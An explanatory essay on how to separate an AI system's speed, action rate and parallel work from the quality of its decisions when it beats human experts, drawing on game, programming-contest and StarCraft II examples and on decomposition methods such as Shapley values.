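# Speed or Better Decisions: Separating Execution Bandwidth from Judgment in Superhuman AI Performance

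## What do execution bandwidth, judgment and headroom mean?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can outperform human experts for two reasons. It may act sooner, more often or in more places at once than any person can, or it may make better choices than a person would in the same position. Most well-known machine victories over experts combine the two, and the final score does not show how much each contributed. Their relative contributions matter for predicting how far AI is likely to pull ahead in fields where it has not yet been compared with experts.

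A trade and a chess game show each of the two reasons almost in isolation. Suppose a share price rises on one exchange while an offer to sell at the old price still stands on another. Any competent trader can see that the offer is now cheap. The program whose order arrives first, by a few microseconds, takes the profit, and the program just behind it gets nothing, even though it computed the same answer. Now suppose a chess program beats a grandmaster from a position that both sides have had days to study. Moving early gains nothing. Both players see the whole board and make one move per turn, so the program can win only by finding better moves.

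*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, argues that machines find better moves, not just the old ones faster. It describes game-playing programs that learned by trial and error and arrived at strategies no human had produced. Memorable anecdotes like these are enough to show that the effect exists, but not to measure its size.

### Execution bandwidth and judgment

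Execution bandwidth is how much a system can do per unit of time. It has three parts, and a system can be strong in one and weak in another. Reaction speed is the delay between an event and the response to it. Action rate is how many actions the system takes per minute once it is under way. Parallel work is how many tasks it runs at the same time. The trading program needs reaction speed above all. A company that runs ten thousand copies of a language model on ten thousand customer files does a lot of work in parallel, even if each copy takes a minute to answer.

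*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, makes similar distinctions. Among the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, it separately lists input and output speed, internal processing speed, and copying. A copy has the original's memory as well as its code, so even the ten-thousandth copy starts with everything the original had learned.

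Parallel work has limits that raw speed does not. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, points out that the task has to split into pieces, that workers lose time communicating, and that no single piece gets finished any sooner. In the notes' example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little faster than one. When many copies attempt the same problem, someone also has to pick out the good attempt, which requires a verifier, meaning an easy and reliable way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A combination lock is its own verifier because it opens only for the right combination, but a proposed corporate strategy has no such check, so a thousand proposals may be worth little more than one.

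Judgment is the quality of a choice when the system and the expert have the same information, number of actions and deadline. Each condition rules out one way of mistaking execution bandwidth for judgment. A system that has read a thousand documents while the expert read ten, or that has had fifty tries, may choose better without reasoning any better.

The definition concerns the choice, not how the system arrived at it. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research on humans, engines and language models, warns against inferring strategic reasoning from good moves, because game results and engine evaluations can show that a move is strong without showing how the player produced it. Being able to grade moves this way makes it easier to compare a machine with an expert, since a referee doesn't first have to settle whether the machine understands chess.

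The same distinction matters in practice in engineering. According to *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), when an automated controller loses skill in a world that keeps changing, its decisions may be arriving too late or may be worse, and faster computation will fix only the lateness.

### Thinking time

Thinking time, the computation or deliberation spent on one decision, makes execution bandwidth and judgment harder to separate. Suppose two copies of a chess program each have a minute to choose a move, but one runs on a computer ten times as fast. The faster copy has ten times the search budget, the number of positions or continuations a program examines before it moves, and will usually find the better move. Both copies had the same information, the same minute and one move to make, so by the definition above the faster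 copy has shown better judgment, even though the two differ only in speed.

Comparing players at equal thinking time would not easily fix this, because human thought and machine computation have no common unit. A grandmaster weighs a few continuations where an engine examines millions, so matches that equalised seconds, positions or energy could each produce a different winner. It seems better to treat thinking time as a separate item between bandwidth and judgment, and to state in each case how much each side had.

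In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter imagines an agent interacting with an environment and considers what happens when either or both speed up. If both speed up equally, their behaviour stays the same, and the change is measurable only by an outside clock. If only the agent speeds up, it can reflect more on each observation, which should lead to better decisions, though new information seems to it to arrive slowly. If only the environment speeds up, the agent gets more information per action but has less time to process it. Hutter suspected a limit in both directions, since reflection can get only so much out of a fixed amount of data, and a fixed processor can search only so much data.

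Extra computation also has to go into a procedure that can use it. Many AI methods are anytime algorithms, which return better answers the longer they run. In simple, well-defined problems, some of these reach the optimum given enough time. Hutter notes that in realistic learning problems they stop improving before they reach it. How much extra speed improves judgment therefore differs from task to task, and Hutter concluded that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw.

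Other researchers have treated deliberation as part of speed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a scoring scheme for artificial general intelligence, gives speed 10% of the total score, counting such things as reading rate and reaction time to a single stimulus. Excessive "thinking" on a simple task counts against the time limit. That rule is sensible for mental arithmetic but would be odd for a merger or a diagnosis, where the client often wants a slower and better answer.

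### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between thinking faster and thinking better is older than the AI systems it now describes. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with advice that would get them released. He called this fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would take more than faster thinking. Vinge found it hard to say what else it would take, but he illustrated the difference by asking, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

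Four years later, Bostrom discussed the dog example in *Genius dogs* (1997), a post to an internet mailing list. He observed that any person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out the steps of any computer program, so a speeded-up human following the right program could do whatever a superintelligence does. He argued that poodles could too. He proposed training twenty of them to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, copying their brains into a very large computer, and having them execute the program of a genius one step at a time, with a majority vote at each step to cancel the mistakes of bored dogs. Yudkowsky (1997) replied the same day that this was entirely wrong, because the intelligence belongs to the program regardless of whether a human, a dog or a computer performs the operations.

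The disagreement is milder than its tone suggests. Speed lets a system carry out more steps, but something has to supply those steps, and a dog on its own will not. Vinge had already allowed that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might be different. By August 1998, Bostrom himself was writing in a draft FAQ that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, though he cautioned that the line between weak and strong might not be at all clear-cut.

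His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, replaced the pair with speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes the definitions. A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Including the collective kind was something of a reversal, because he had excluded companies and the scientific community in an earlier essay, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* He did not consider them intellects, and remarked that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

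Speed and collective superintelligence correspond fairly closely to execution bandwidth, and quality superintelligence to judgment. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 5*, the book also claims that these forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at now, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could eventually build the others. Which form arrives first may therefore matter little for questions about the far future, but a forecast of the next few years in law or medicine depends on direct reach.

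*Where AI Provides Value* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, offers a more recent scheme that starts from workplaces. It sorts the advantages of AI into speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Their example of speed is sharpening blurry images, which people do well but far too slowly for video. Their example of scale is online advertising, where software decides thousands of times per second whether a display slot is worth the price. Scope means covering more subjects than any one person can, perhaps without being best at any of them. Sophistication means taking more factors into account, as when the chess computer Deep Blue looked a dozen or more moves ahead. They argue that an AI system does not need superhuman accuracy to displace people, since being good and fast may be enough.

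Speed and scale are bandwidth. Sophistication covers both judgment and thinking time, and Deep Blue's look-ahead is a clear example of thinking time. Scope is neither bandwidth nor judgment. It gives a machine an advantage over a single expert, but that advantage mostly disappears against a team of specialists. Schneier and Sanders also make two observations that complicate adding these advantages together. First, with a fixed amount of computing power, an operator generally has to give up some sophistication to get scale, because the processors that run a thousand shallow copies could have run one deep one. Second, a large enough difference in speed can become a difference in kind. High-frequency trading, they write, allows strategies that did not exist before, and a slow trader could not have used those strategies however good his judgment.

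### The observed gap and headroom

The observed gap is the measured difference between an AI system and the best human experts under stated conditions. In chess and other two-player games the usual unit is the Elo point, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

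where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Elo ratings come only from results within a particular pool of players. They are good for measuring who is ahead and by how much, and contain no information about how far the leader is from perfect play.

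Headroom is how far the best human experts fall short of the best performance the task allows. If H is the experts' score, A the machine's and B the best possible, the observed gap is A − H and the headroom is B − H. The best possible score can be less than perfect because chance in the task itself may set a limit, called the noise ceiling. For example, nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. If experts already perform at the noise ceiling, there is no headroom, even if many of their calls are wrong.

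Hutter's examples show how much B can vary. In tic-tac-toe, an optimal strategy is easy to find, and no intelligence can improve on it. In chess, searching every line to the end of the game would be optimal, but this is computationally infeasible, so players can only get closer to optimal play. Hutter doubted that people in general are "already near-optimal goal achievers", but he could not rule it out.

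A program can beat people without playing perfectly, and in a solved game researchers can measure how far it falls short. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained programs to play Connect Four using the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A Connect Four solver gives the exact value of every move. In 60 games of self-play, the programs' moves agreed with the solver 78.5% of the time, and every game contained at least one error. Adding the solver's answers to the training raised agreement to 84.9%, but every game still contained an error. These small training runs are weak evidence of how far the best chess engines fall short of perfect play, but they show that a program can play strongly and still have considerable headroom.

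B also depends on the rules about time. The best result a trader could achieve at human speed is lower than the best at any speed, so a fast machine may have a lot of headroom in a market where a throttled one has very little. Throttling means restricting a machine to human speed, action rate or number of attempts.

H also changes with the tools experts have, such as an accountant's spreadsheet. Vinge claimed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Much ordinary software supplies bandwidth, such as fast arithmetic and search, so a machine's lead over an unaided expert may shrink considerably once the expert can use the usual programs. Genewein and colleagues call the human threshold a moving target for this reason, and point out that people with unrestricted tools could in principle match a superintelligence by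 first building one. They set the comparison at tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years with the technology of 2010.

Actual experiments often use something in between. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human researchers at choosing experiments, gave the humans an AI coding agent for programming but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. This is a reasonable way to isolate one skill, and the resulting gap between the AI systems and the humans applies to experts working under that restriction. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to report how much time and which resources the human participants had.

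### Why a forecaster needs the split

Suppose an AI system reviews a thousand insurance claims a day and a skilled assessor reviews twenty, with the same error rate. The system has fifty times the output but no better judgment. A forecaster who applies that fiftyfold advantage to a field where only one decision a year matters, such as where to site a hospital, will expect far too much. A forecaster who notices only that the system's judgment is ordinary may miss how much it can achieve where a good verifier can find one excellent result among a thousand attempts. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, rises about tenfold a year. Bandwidth can rise with it for as long as there is useful work to do, but judgment stops improving at the noise ceiling, and in some fields the best experts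 may already be near it. Forecasters disagree about how many fields those are and about whether speed matters much outside games, so they can accept the same observed gap and still make very different predictions.

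## How can the two advantages be measured separately?

The observed performance gap is between a person working at human speed and a machine working at machine speed. To work out how much of it comes from judgment and how much from bandwidth, researchers also need results from two competitors that rarely exist outside an experiment: one with the machine's judgment and a person's bandwidth, and one with a person's judgment and the machine's bandwidth.

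Let Y(judgment, bandwidth) stand for performance. As an invented example, suppose each competitor has a week to search a large company's accounts for errors, and Y is the number of genuine findings:

| | Human bandwidth | Machine bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | 10 | 30 |
| Machine judgment | 12 | 48 |

An ordinary contest gives only two of the four numbers, 10 and 48 findings, which differ by 38. To estimate the other two, researchers can slow the machine down, give the human more time, count actions instead of seconds, equalise cost or attempts, or keep the same executor and change who decides. Even with all four numbers, dividing the 38 findings between speed and judgment is harder than it looks.

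### Dividing the gap

Replacing the human's judgment with the machine's raises findings from 10 to 12, so judgment adds 2. Then replacing the human's bandwidth raises findings from 12 to 48, so bandwidth adds 36. In the opposite order, bandwidth raises findings from 10 to 30, adding 20, and judgment raises them from 30 to 48, adding 18. Judgment accounts for 5% of the gap if it is replaced first and 47% if it is replaced second, and both calculations are correct.

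The order matters because each advantage makes the other more valuable. A better eye for a suspicious entry is worth little to a competitor who can examine a few hundred entries, and much more to one who can examine them all. The size of this interaction is

48 − 12 − 30 + 10 = 16.

The gap therefore consists of 2 findings from judgment alone, 20 from bandwidth alone and 16 that appear only when the machine has both. Substituting one advantage at a time attributes all 16 to whichever comes second.

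*Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), which concerns statistical explanations of differences between groups, compares an interaction to instant coffee. The drink needs both powder and water, so crediting the pleasure of drinking it to one of them based on which went into the cup first is arbitrary. When the order in which the causes changed is unknown, the paper favours reporting the interaction as a separate term. That advice fits here because a machine does not start with human abilities and then gain better judgment and speed one after the other.

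Someone who needs a single number for each advantage can use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. It averages each advantage's contribution over every order in which the advantages can be added. Judgment gets (2 + 18)/2 = 10 findings and bandwidth gets (36 + 20)/2 = 28, which splits the interaction equally between them. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies the method to financial forecasts, points out that each order divides the gap exactly, so the average does too.

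The Shapley average can hide how much judgment adds at a particular speed, which is what a forecaster most wants to know. Suppose the two mixed competitors had found 20 and 38 errors instead of 12 and 30. Judgment would then add 10 and bandwidth 28 whichever is added first, with no interaction, and the Shapley values would be the same as before. But in a field where the machine has to work at a human pace, its judgment would lead to 10 extra findings in the new case and only 2 in the original. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) makes the same criticism of Shapley averages in comparisons of social groups, that they cannot distinguish situations a researcher may want to tell apart.

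Judgment's share of the gap also depends on the scale. In the original example, machine judgment multiplies findings by 1.2 at human bandwidth and by 1.6 at machine bandwidth, and the whole gap is a factor of 4.8. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives judgment 21% of the gap instead of 26%. A statement such as "a quarter of the machine's lead was judgment" is therefore incomplete without the convention used to calculate it. It seems better to publish all four numbers where they exist, so that readers can calculate whichever share they need.

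### Keeping the same executor

The most direct way to fill in the table is to keep the executor the same and vary who decides. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo came close to this when it beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between humans and game programs, recounts that a person typed each position into the system and placed its stones on the board. Physical speed therefore cannot explain the result, although AlphaGo's computation between moves might. *TasteVal* applies a similar idea to research by leaving the programming to an AI coding agent.

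Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, carried out a complete set of substitutions, though only between AI systems. They divided a language-model agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The planning module breaks the task into steps, the reasoning module works out what to do next, the action module turns decisions into operations, and the reflection module analyses failures. A small model, Llama3-8b-instruct, ran all four modules at first. The researchers then replaced its modules with those of a model under test, in all 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and measured the success rate of each combination on tasks such as shopping, mathematics and robot control. If v(S) is the success rate with the set S of modules replaced, and n is the number of modules, the Shapley value of module i is

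φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summed over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the gain from adding module i to that set, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before it. With two components both weights are one half, which gives the simple average in the auditing example.

Judgment is harder to separate from execution in people. The hardest number to obtain is the 30, for human judgment at machine bandwidth, because no auditor can direct ten thousand assistants individually. The auditor could write rules for software to apply to every entry, but the experiment would then measure the rules, which may be cruder than the auditor's judgment of a single case. A milder problem arises when people carry out a machine's plan. The plan may depend on rapid corrections that they cannot make, which can make the machine's judgment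 look worse than it is.

### Throttling the machine

Throttling aims at the 12 in the table. Any lead that survives it must come from something other than the bandwidth removed.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives a general argument for experiments of this kind. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know more than their clumsiness shows. Firestone first recommends placing human limits on machines and seeing whether a difference in behaviour shrinks. In one experiment he describes, Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of image-recognition programs and looked for small changes to pictures that would still fool the programs. Those changes also fooled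 people who saw the pictures briefly, so some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the difference between seeing through an eye and reading a digital file.

Competence in this sense is not quite the same as judgment, since two players can make equally good choices from very different knowledge. Firestone also writes mainly about machine failures that may be less damning than they look, whereas throttling is usually used to study machine successes. But his reasoning applies to successes too. He mentions that game programs often have a constant view of the whole map, fast calculation and superhuman response times, and that these could explain some of their strange-looking play.

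Experimenters can easily limit the wrong quantity. OpenAI gave its program for the team video game Dota 2 a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly comparable to a person's. According to Canaan and colleagues, the AI researcher Mike Cook observed that the program still interrupted opponents' spells and coordinated its abilities in ways that looked impossible for humans. Average action rates can also mislead. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar averaged fewer actions per minute than its professional opponent, but Korzekwa (2019) found in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that it concentrated its bursts of actions in combat.

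Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a contest can be unfair:

- input, meaning what each side can perceive
- output, including the available actions, reaction speed and precision
- experience of the game
- knowledge compiled by others, such as opening books
- computing power
- psychological states such as fear and fatigue
- common sense about the world outside the game

Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would require an artificial system essentially equivalent to a human. This is a strong objection to treating a game victory as proof of human-level intelligence. It is a weaker objection to separating bandwidth from judgment, which does not require equality in all seven respects. A throttle should mainly limit output, a comparison of judgment requires equal input, and computing power corresponds to thinking time. Experience can remain unequal, because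 judgment is the quality of a choice, however the player came to make it. They also observe that people praise a human player for calculating further ahead or knowing more about the game, but call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

A throttled program also needs a chance to adapt, because the strategies it learned at full speed may work only at full speed. If it loses under the limit, the cause could be poor judgment or just the wrong training. Retraining under the limit largely removes this doubt but is expensive. A win without retraining is easier to interpret than a loss, since the program won despite the handicap.

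### Giving the human more time

Giving the human more time helps isolate the machine's speed advantage. If an expert given a month can match what a machine does in a day, the machine's lead in the original contest came largely from speed.

*PaperBench* (2025) shows how much a comparison between humans and a model can depend on the time limit. The task was to replicate machine-learning research papers. Eight people who held or were studying for PhDs in the field attempted four of them, with three independent attempts per paper, and the researchers compared their progress with a 36-hour run of OpenAI's model o1. The model led in the early stages, while the humans were perhaps still digesting the papers, but its scores mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. o1 dates from 2024 and current agents can work productively for much longer, so that crossover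 time is out of date, but measuring scores over time is still more informative than measuring them at a single deadline.

*VeriWeb* (2025), a test of long searches for information on the web, took the opposite approach and limited people's time. Human annotators had produced all the reference answers, typically in sessions of one to two hours, so the researchers expected people to score close to 100% without a time limit. When people had only 12 minutes per task, roughly what the AI agents needed, their reported scores ranged from 1 to 47. An agent that beats people under this limit has not shown better judgment about where to look or what to believe, since people got the answers right when they had more time.

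More time is an imperfect substitute for more bandwidth because it also gives an expert longer to think. An expert who does better when given a month may be making better choices as well as more of them. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* warns that people tire, while an algorithm can repeat a task many times without fatigue. People also learn as they work, so an expert's judgment can change over the month. The method also requires a situation that doesn't change while the expert thinks. A trader given ten minutes to consider a price that lasted ten microseconds has to work from a recording, so the experiment measures which trades he would have chosen but not how the market would have responded.

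### Counting actions instead of seconds

An experimenter can also remove the time limit and give both sides the same number of actions. Chess players alternate moves, and a laboratory could allow a scientist and an AI system twenty experiments each. Reaction speed and action rate then no longer matter, so the comparison measures how much each side achieves per action.

Thinking time is still unequal unless the experimenter limits it separately, which is why search in chess and Go needs its own limit. It may also be unclear what counts as one action. In Dota 2, OpenAI's program could specify an ability, a target and an offset in a single command, where a human needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. The program also received the health of every visible unit as data, while a human has to click on the units one by one. If each command and each click counts as one action, the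 human uses many of the allowed actions on steps the program doesn't need. Counting decisions would be fairer than counting clicks, but the experimenter then has to decide where one decision ends and the next begins.

Comparing performance at an equal number of actions also leaves out an advantage that users may care about. Canaan and colleagues remark that a high action rate may seem unfair in a game and yet be exactly what a real application needs. The comparison is suitable for predicting performance in fields where actions are scarce, such as drug trials, but it would underestimate the machine in fields where actions are plentiful.

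### Equal attempts or equal cost

Suppose a machine solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts and an expert solves it in 60%. With one attempt each, the expert is far more likely to succeed. Now suppose one attempt by the expert costs as much as fifty by the machine, and the buyer needs only one success.

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

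1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance that all 50 attempts fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so the machine succeeds about 92% of the time. It needs only 18 attempts to overtake the expert's 60%, even though each attempt still has only a 5% chance of success. The expert would reach about 94% with three independent attempts.

Giving a person and a machine equal numbers of attempts comes closer to comparing their judgment, while comparing them at equal cost helps a buyer decide whom to hire. Results at equal cost also depend on prices. If the machine's price halves, the same money buys a hundred attempts and the chance of at least one success rises above 99%, even though each attempt is no better than before. Money is at least a common unit for people and machines. Canaan and colleagues consider energy as an alternative, but point out that it is hard to separate the energy a person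 uses to play the game from the energy used to stay alive.

The 92% also applies only if someone can recognise a successful attempt. Fifty attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, produce on average two or three right answers and more than forty wrong ones. Without a verifier, a buyer who picks one at random still has a 5% chance of getting a right answer.

An unreliable verifier can spoil most of the benefit. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success when a system picks at random among the attempts its verifier accepts. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. After N attempts the chance of handing in a right answer is

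(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. Suppose that, in the example above, the verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in twenty. Then a = 0.05 and s = 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, so a/s is about 0.51. Fifty attempts now succeed about 51% of the time, as would fifty thousand, so the expert is ahead again.

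Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short programs, kept those that passed a standard set of tests, and ran them through a more thorough set. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the thorough ones. Some of these models could never match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. When the researchers also penalized faulty submissions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. A proof checker avoids this problem because it rejects false proofs, so repeated attempts are much more valuable in formal mathematics than in fields that rely on partial tests or opinion.

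Independence is the other weak assumption. A 5% success rate could mean a 5% chance on every problem, or certain success on one problem in twenty and certain failure on the rest. In the second case, fifty attempts solve no more problems than one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to calculate 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for each problem and then average the results. Because the formula's value rises more slowly as p increases, this average is lower than the figure for the average p whenever difficulty varies. According to the same paper, a model's success rates on one attempt and over 256 attempts can move in opposite directions.

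In Iyengar's example, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate per attempt on 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would be expected to solve 96% of them within ten attempts. The measured rates for individual problems imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model helped less than one might hope because it tended to fail on the same problems. With enough attempts, at least one correct answer appeared for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) had found a similar pattern. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose above 95%, while the usual ways of picking an answer stopped improving before 100 attempts.

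### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the value of extra attempts unusually clearly. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students, with six problems worth 100 points each. An automatic grader acts as a verifier by awarding points for the parts of a problem that each program solves, but contestants may submit only 50 programs per problem.

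OpenAI entered a specialised model called o1-ioi in the 2024 contest, under the same ten-hour time limit as the human contestants. The model generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. The system then grouped programs that gave identical outputs on test inputs the model had written, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs. OpenAI later relaxed the submission limit, and also ran a newer model, o3, on the same problems under the original limit. The gold-medal threshold was about 360 points.

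| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, chosen at random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, chosen by its selection method | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3, chosen by length of computation | 50 | 395.64 |

o1-ioi scored in the 49th percentile with 50 submissions and would have won gold with 10,000. The model was the same, and the extra 149 points came from more access to the grader. The good programs were already among the candidates, but the selection method did not pick them out within 50 submissions. It still scored 57 points more than random selection, and that gain looks more like judgment because it came from making better use of the same number of submissions. The grader contributed a little to this gain too, because the system stopped submitting for parts it had solved and used those parts to rule out candidates for harder ones.

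The o3 result shows a different kind of improvement. Under the human limit, o3 scored 183 points more than o1-ioi while drawing on only about a thousand candidates per problem, so more attempts cannot account for the gain. OpenAI attributes it to further training, after which o3 would, for example, write a slow but reliable program to check a faster one. Longer thinking may also have contributed, because the comparison did not equalise the computation used for each candidate, and OpenAI submitted the 50 candidates that had used the most. The test was also retrospective, though the problems postdated o3's training data and OpenAI searched for leaks.

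By 2026, the same limit no longer kept machines below the best humans. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports an unofficial live run on the IOI 2026 problems in which the system scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the top human. The system had the same hours as the contestants, no internet access and 50 submissions per problem. To produce those submissions, it generated up to 1,800 programs per problem and used up to 760 graphics processors. The limit restricts only the programs sent to the grader, so the system could still write far more private drafts than any student could in five hours.

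More private attempts can raise a score considerably. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 on the 2025 problems within 2,000 generated programs, just over the gold threshold of 438.3, and 507.66 within 5,000. Before the 2026 contest, Ficek and colleagues traded some quality per attempt for more attempts by compressing their model. It ran 3.7 times as fast, but its score on a single attempt at the 2025 problems fell from 59.4% to 52.8% of the maximum. They thought this worthwhile because their method generates programs in large batches, submits ten, and uses the grader's response to guide the next batch.

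The system also had to choose which 50 of 1,800 programs to submit without seeing the official scores for the current batch, so bandwidth alone does not explain the victory. Measuring how much that choice contributed would require a run with 50 random submissions, as OpenAI did for o1-ioi, and a run with far fewer private drafts. Ficek and colleagues describe their result as a comparison of whole systems under equal time and submission limits, not an equal-resource comparison with the human contestants.

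## In real-time video games and racing, how much came from faster action?

A real-time game keeps running while a player thinks, so execution bandwidth ought to matter more there than in most contests. In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army of dozens of units, mostly without seeing what the opponent is doing. Players distinguish macro, the management of the economy and the overall plan, from micro, the control of individual units in a fight. Good micro can let a smaller army beat a larger one, so a program with mediocre plans might still win by controlling its units faster than any human could.

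In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played five games against each of two StarCraft II professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and won all ten. MaNa was the more informative opponent because he specialised in Protoss, the only one of the game's three races that AlphaStar could then play. TLO normally played another race.

### Why the average action rate misled

In its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, DeepMind reported that the program averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. AlphaStar took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions, large and small, rather than through its click rate, reaction time or view of the game.

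But professionals make many actions that achieve nothing. TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys. In the second game against MaNa, which Korzekwa examined closely, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. MaNa reached his five-second peak of 615 early in the game by repeatedly switching his selection between his workers and his main building, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar peaked at 495 in the battle that probably decided the game. When Korzekwa added pointless commands to his own play, his average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before.

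High human peaks can be misleading even when the actions are useful. The top player Serral sustained 600 APM for ten seconds partly by holding down a key to repeat the same production order. Korzekwa therefore looked at combat separately, using the five MaNa games and 15 recorded games between professionals. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but mostly 200 to 350 during it. After excluding repeated clicks and orders to the base, he found none clearly above 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat 14 times, without wasted clicks, and its combat peak was close to 500 or higher in every win against MaNa. One professional won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

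DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's action rate. According to the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan, the limits were 600 actions per minute (APM) over any five seconds, 400 over 15 seconds and 300 over a minute. The five-second limit allows 50 actions, so a program that makes all 50 in two seconds briefly reaches 1,500 APM. Viewers spotted bursts of 900 and even 1,500 APM. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions sometimes exceeded those of both players.

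Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the result, and he thought AlphaStar probably won through speed. His estimate of the human limit is approximate, because he judged by eye which moments counted as combat and used software that could misplace events by a few seconds. But the difference he found was in the kind of action that wins battles, so it is much better evidence than the averages.

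Speed was still far from enough. Irpan pointed out that earlier StarCraft bots made thousands of actions a minute but came nowhere near professional level. Micro, the control of individual units in combat, also requires a rapid series of judgments about when to attack and when to retreat, and he was impressed by AlphaStar's.

AlphaStar's speed and judgment were hard to separate in its use of Stalkers, units that can teleport a short distance, because the two interacted as in the auditing example. Opponents can normally counter a large force of Stalkers with a unit called the Immortal, but in the fourth game AlphaStar's Stalkers wore down and destroyed all of MaNa's Immortals. The same choice of army might have been a mistake for a human. It was a good choice for AlphaStar largely because it could control the units so quickly and precisely.

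### The whole-map view and the loss to MaNa

AlphaStar's advantage in the ten December games was partly one of information. A human player sees one screenful of the map in detail and has to move a camera to see the rest, while AlphaStar received a list of every unit its own forces could see, anywhere on the map. It spent no actions on looking around and could direct fights in several places at once. When MaNa sent in Dark Templars, which show up on a human's screen only as a faint shimmer, AlphaStar immediately started building units that could detect them.

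DeepMind replied that AlphaStar shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. But that rate measures how often the program changed where it acted, and it could still notice an attack elsewhere without first moving a camera.

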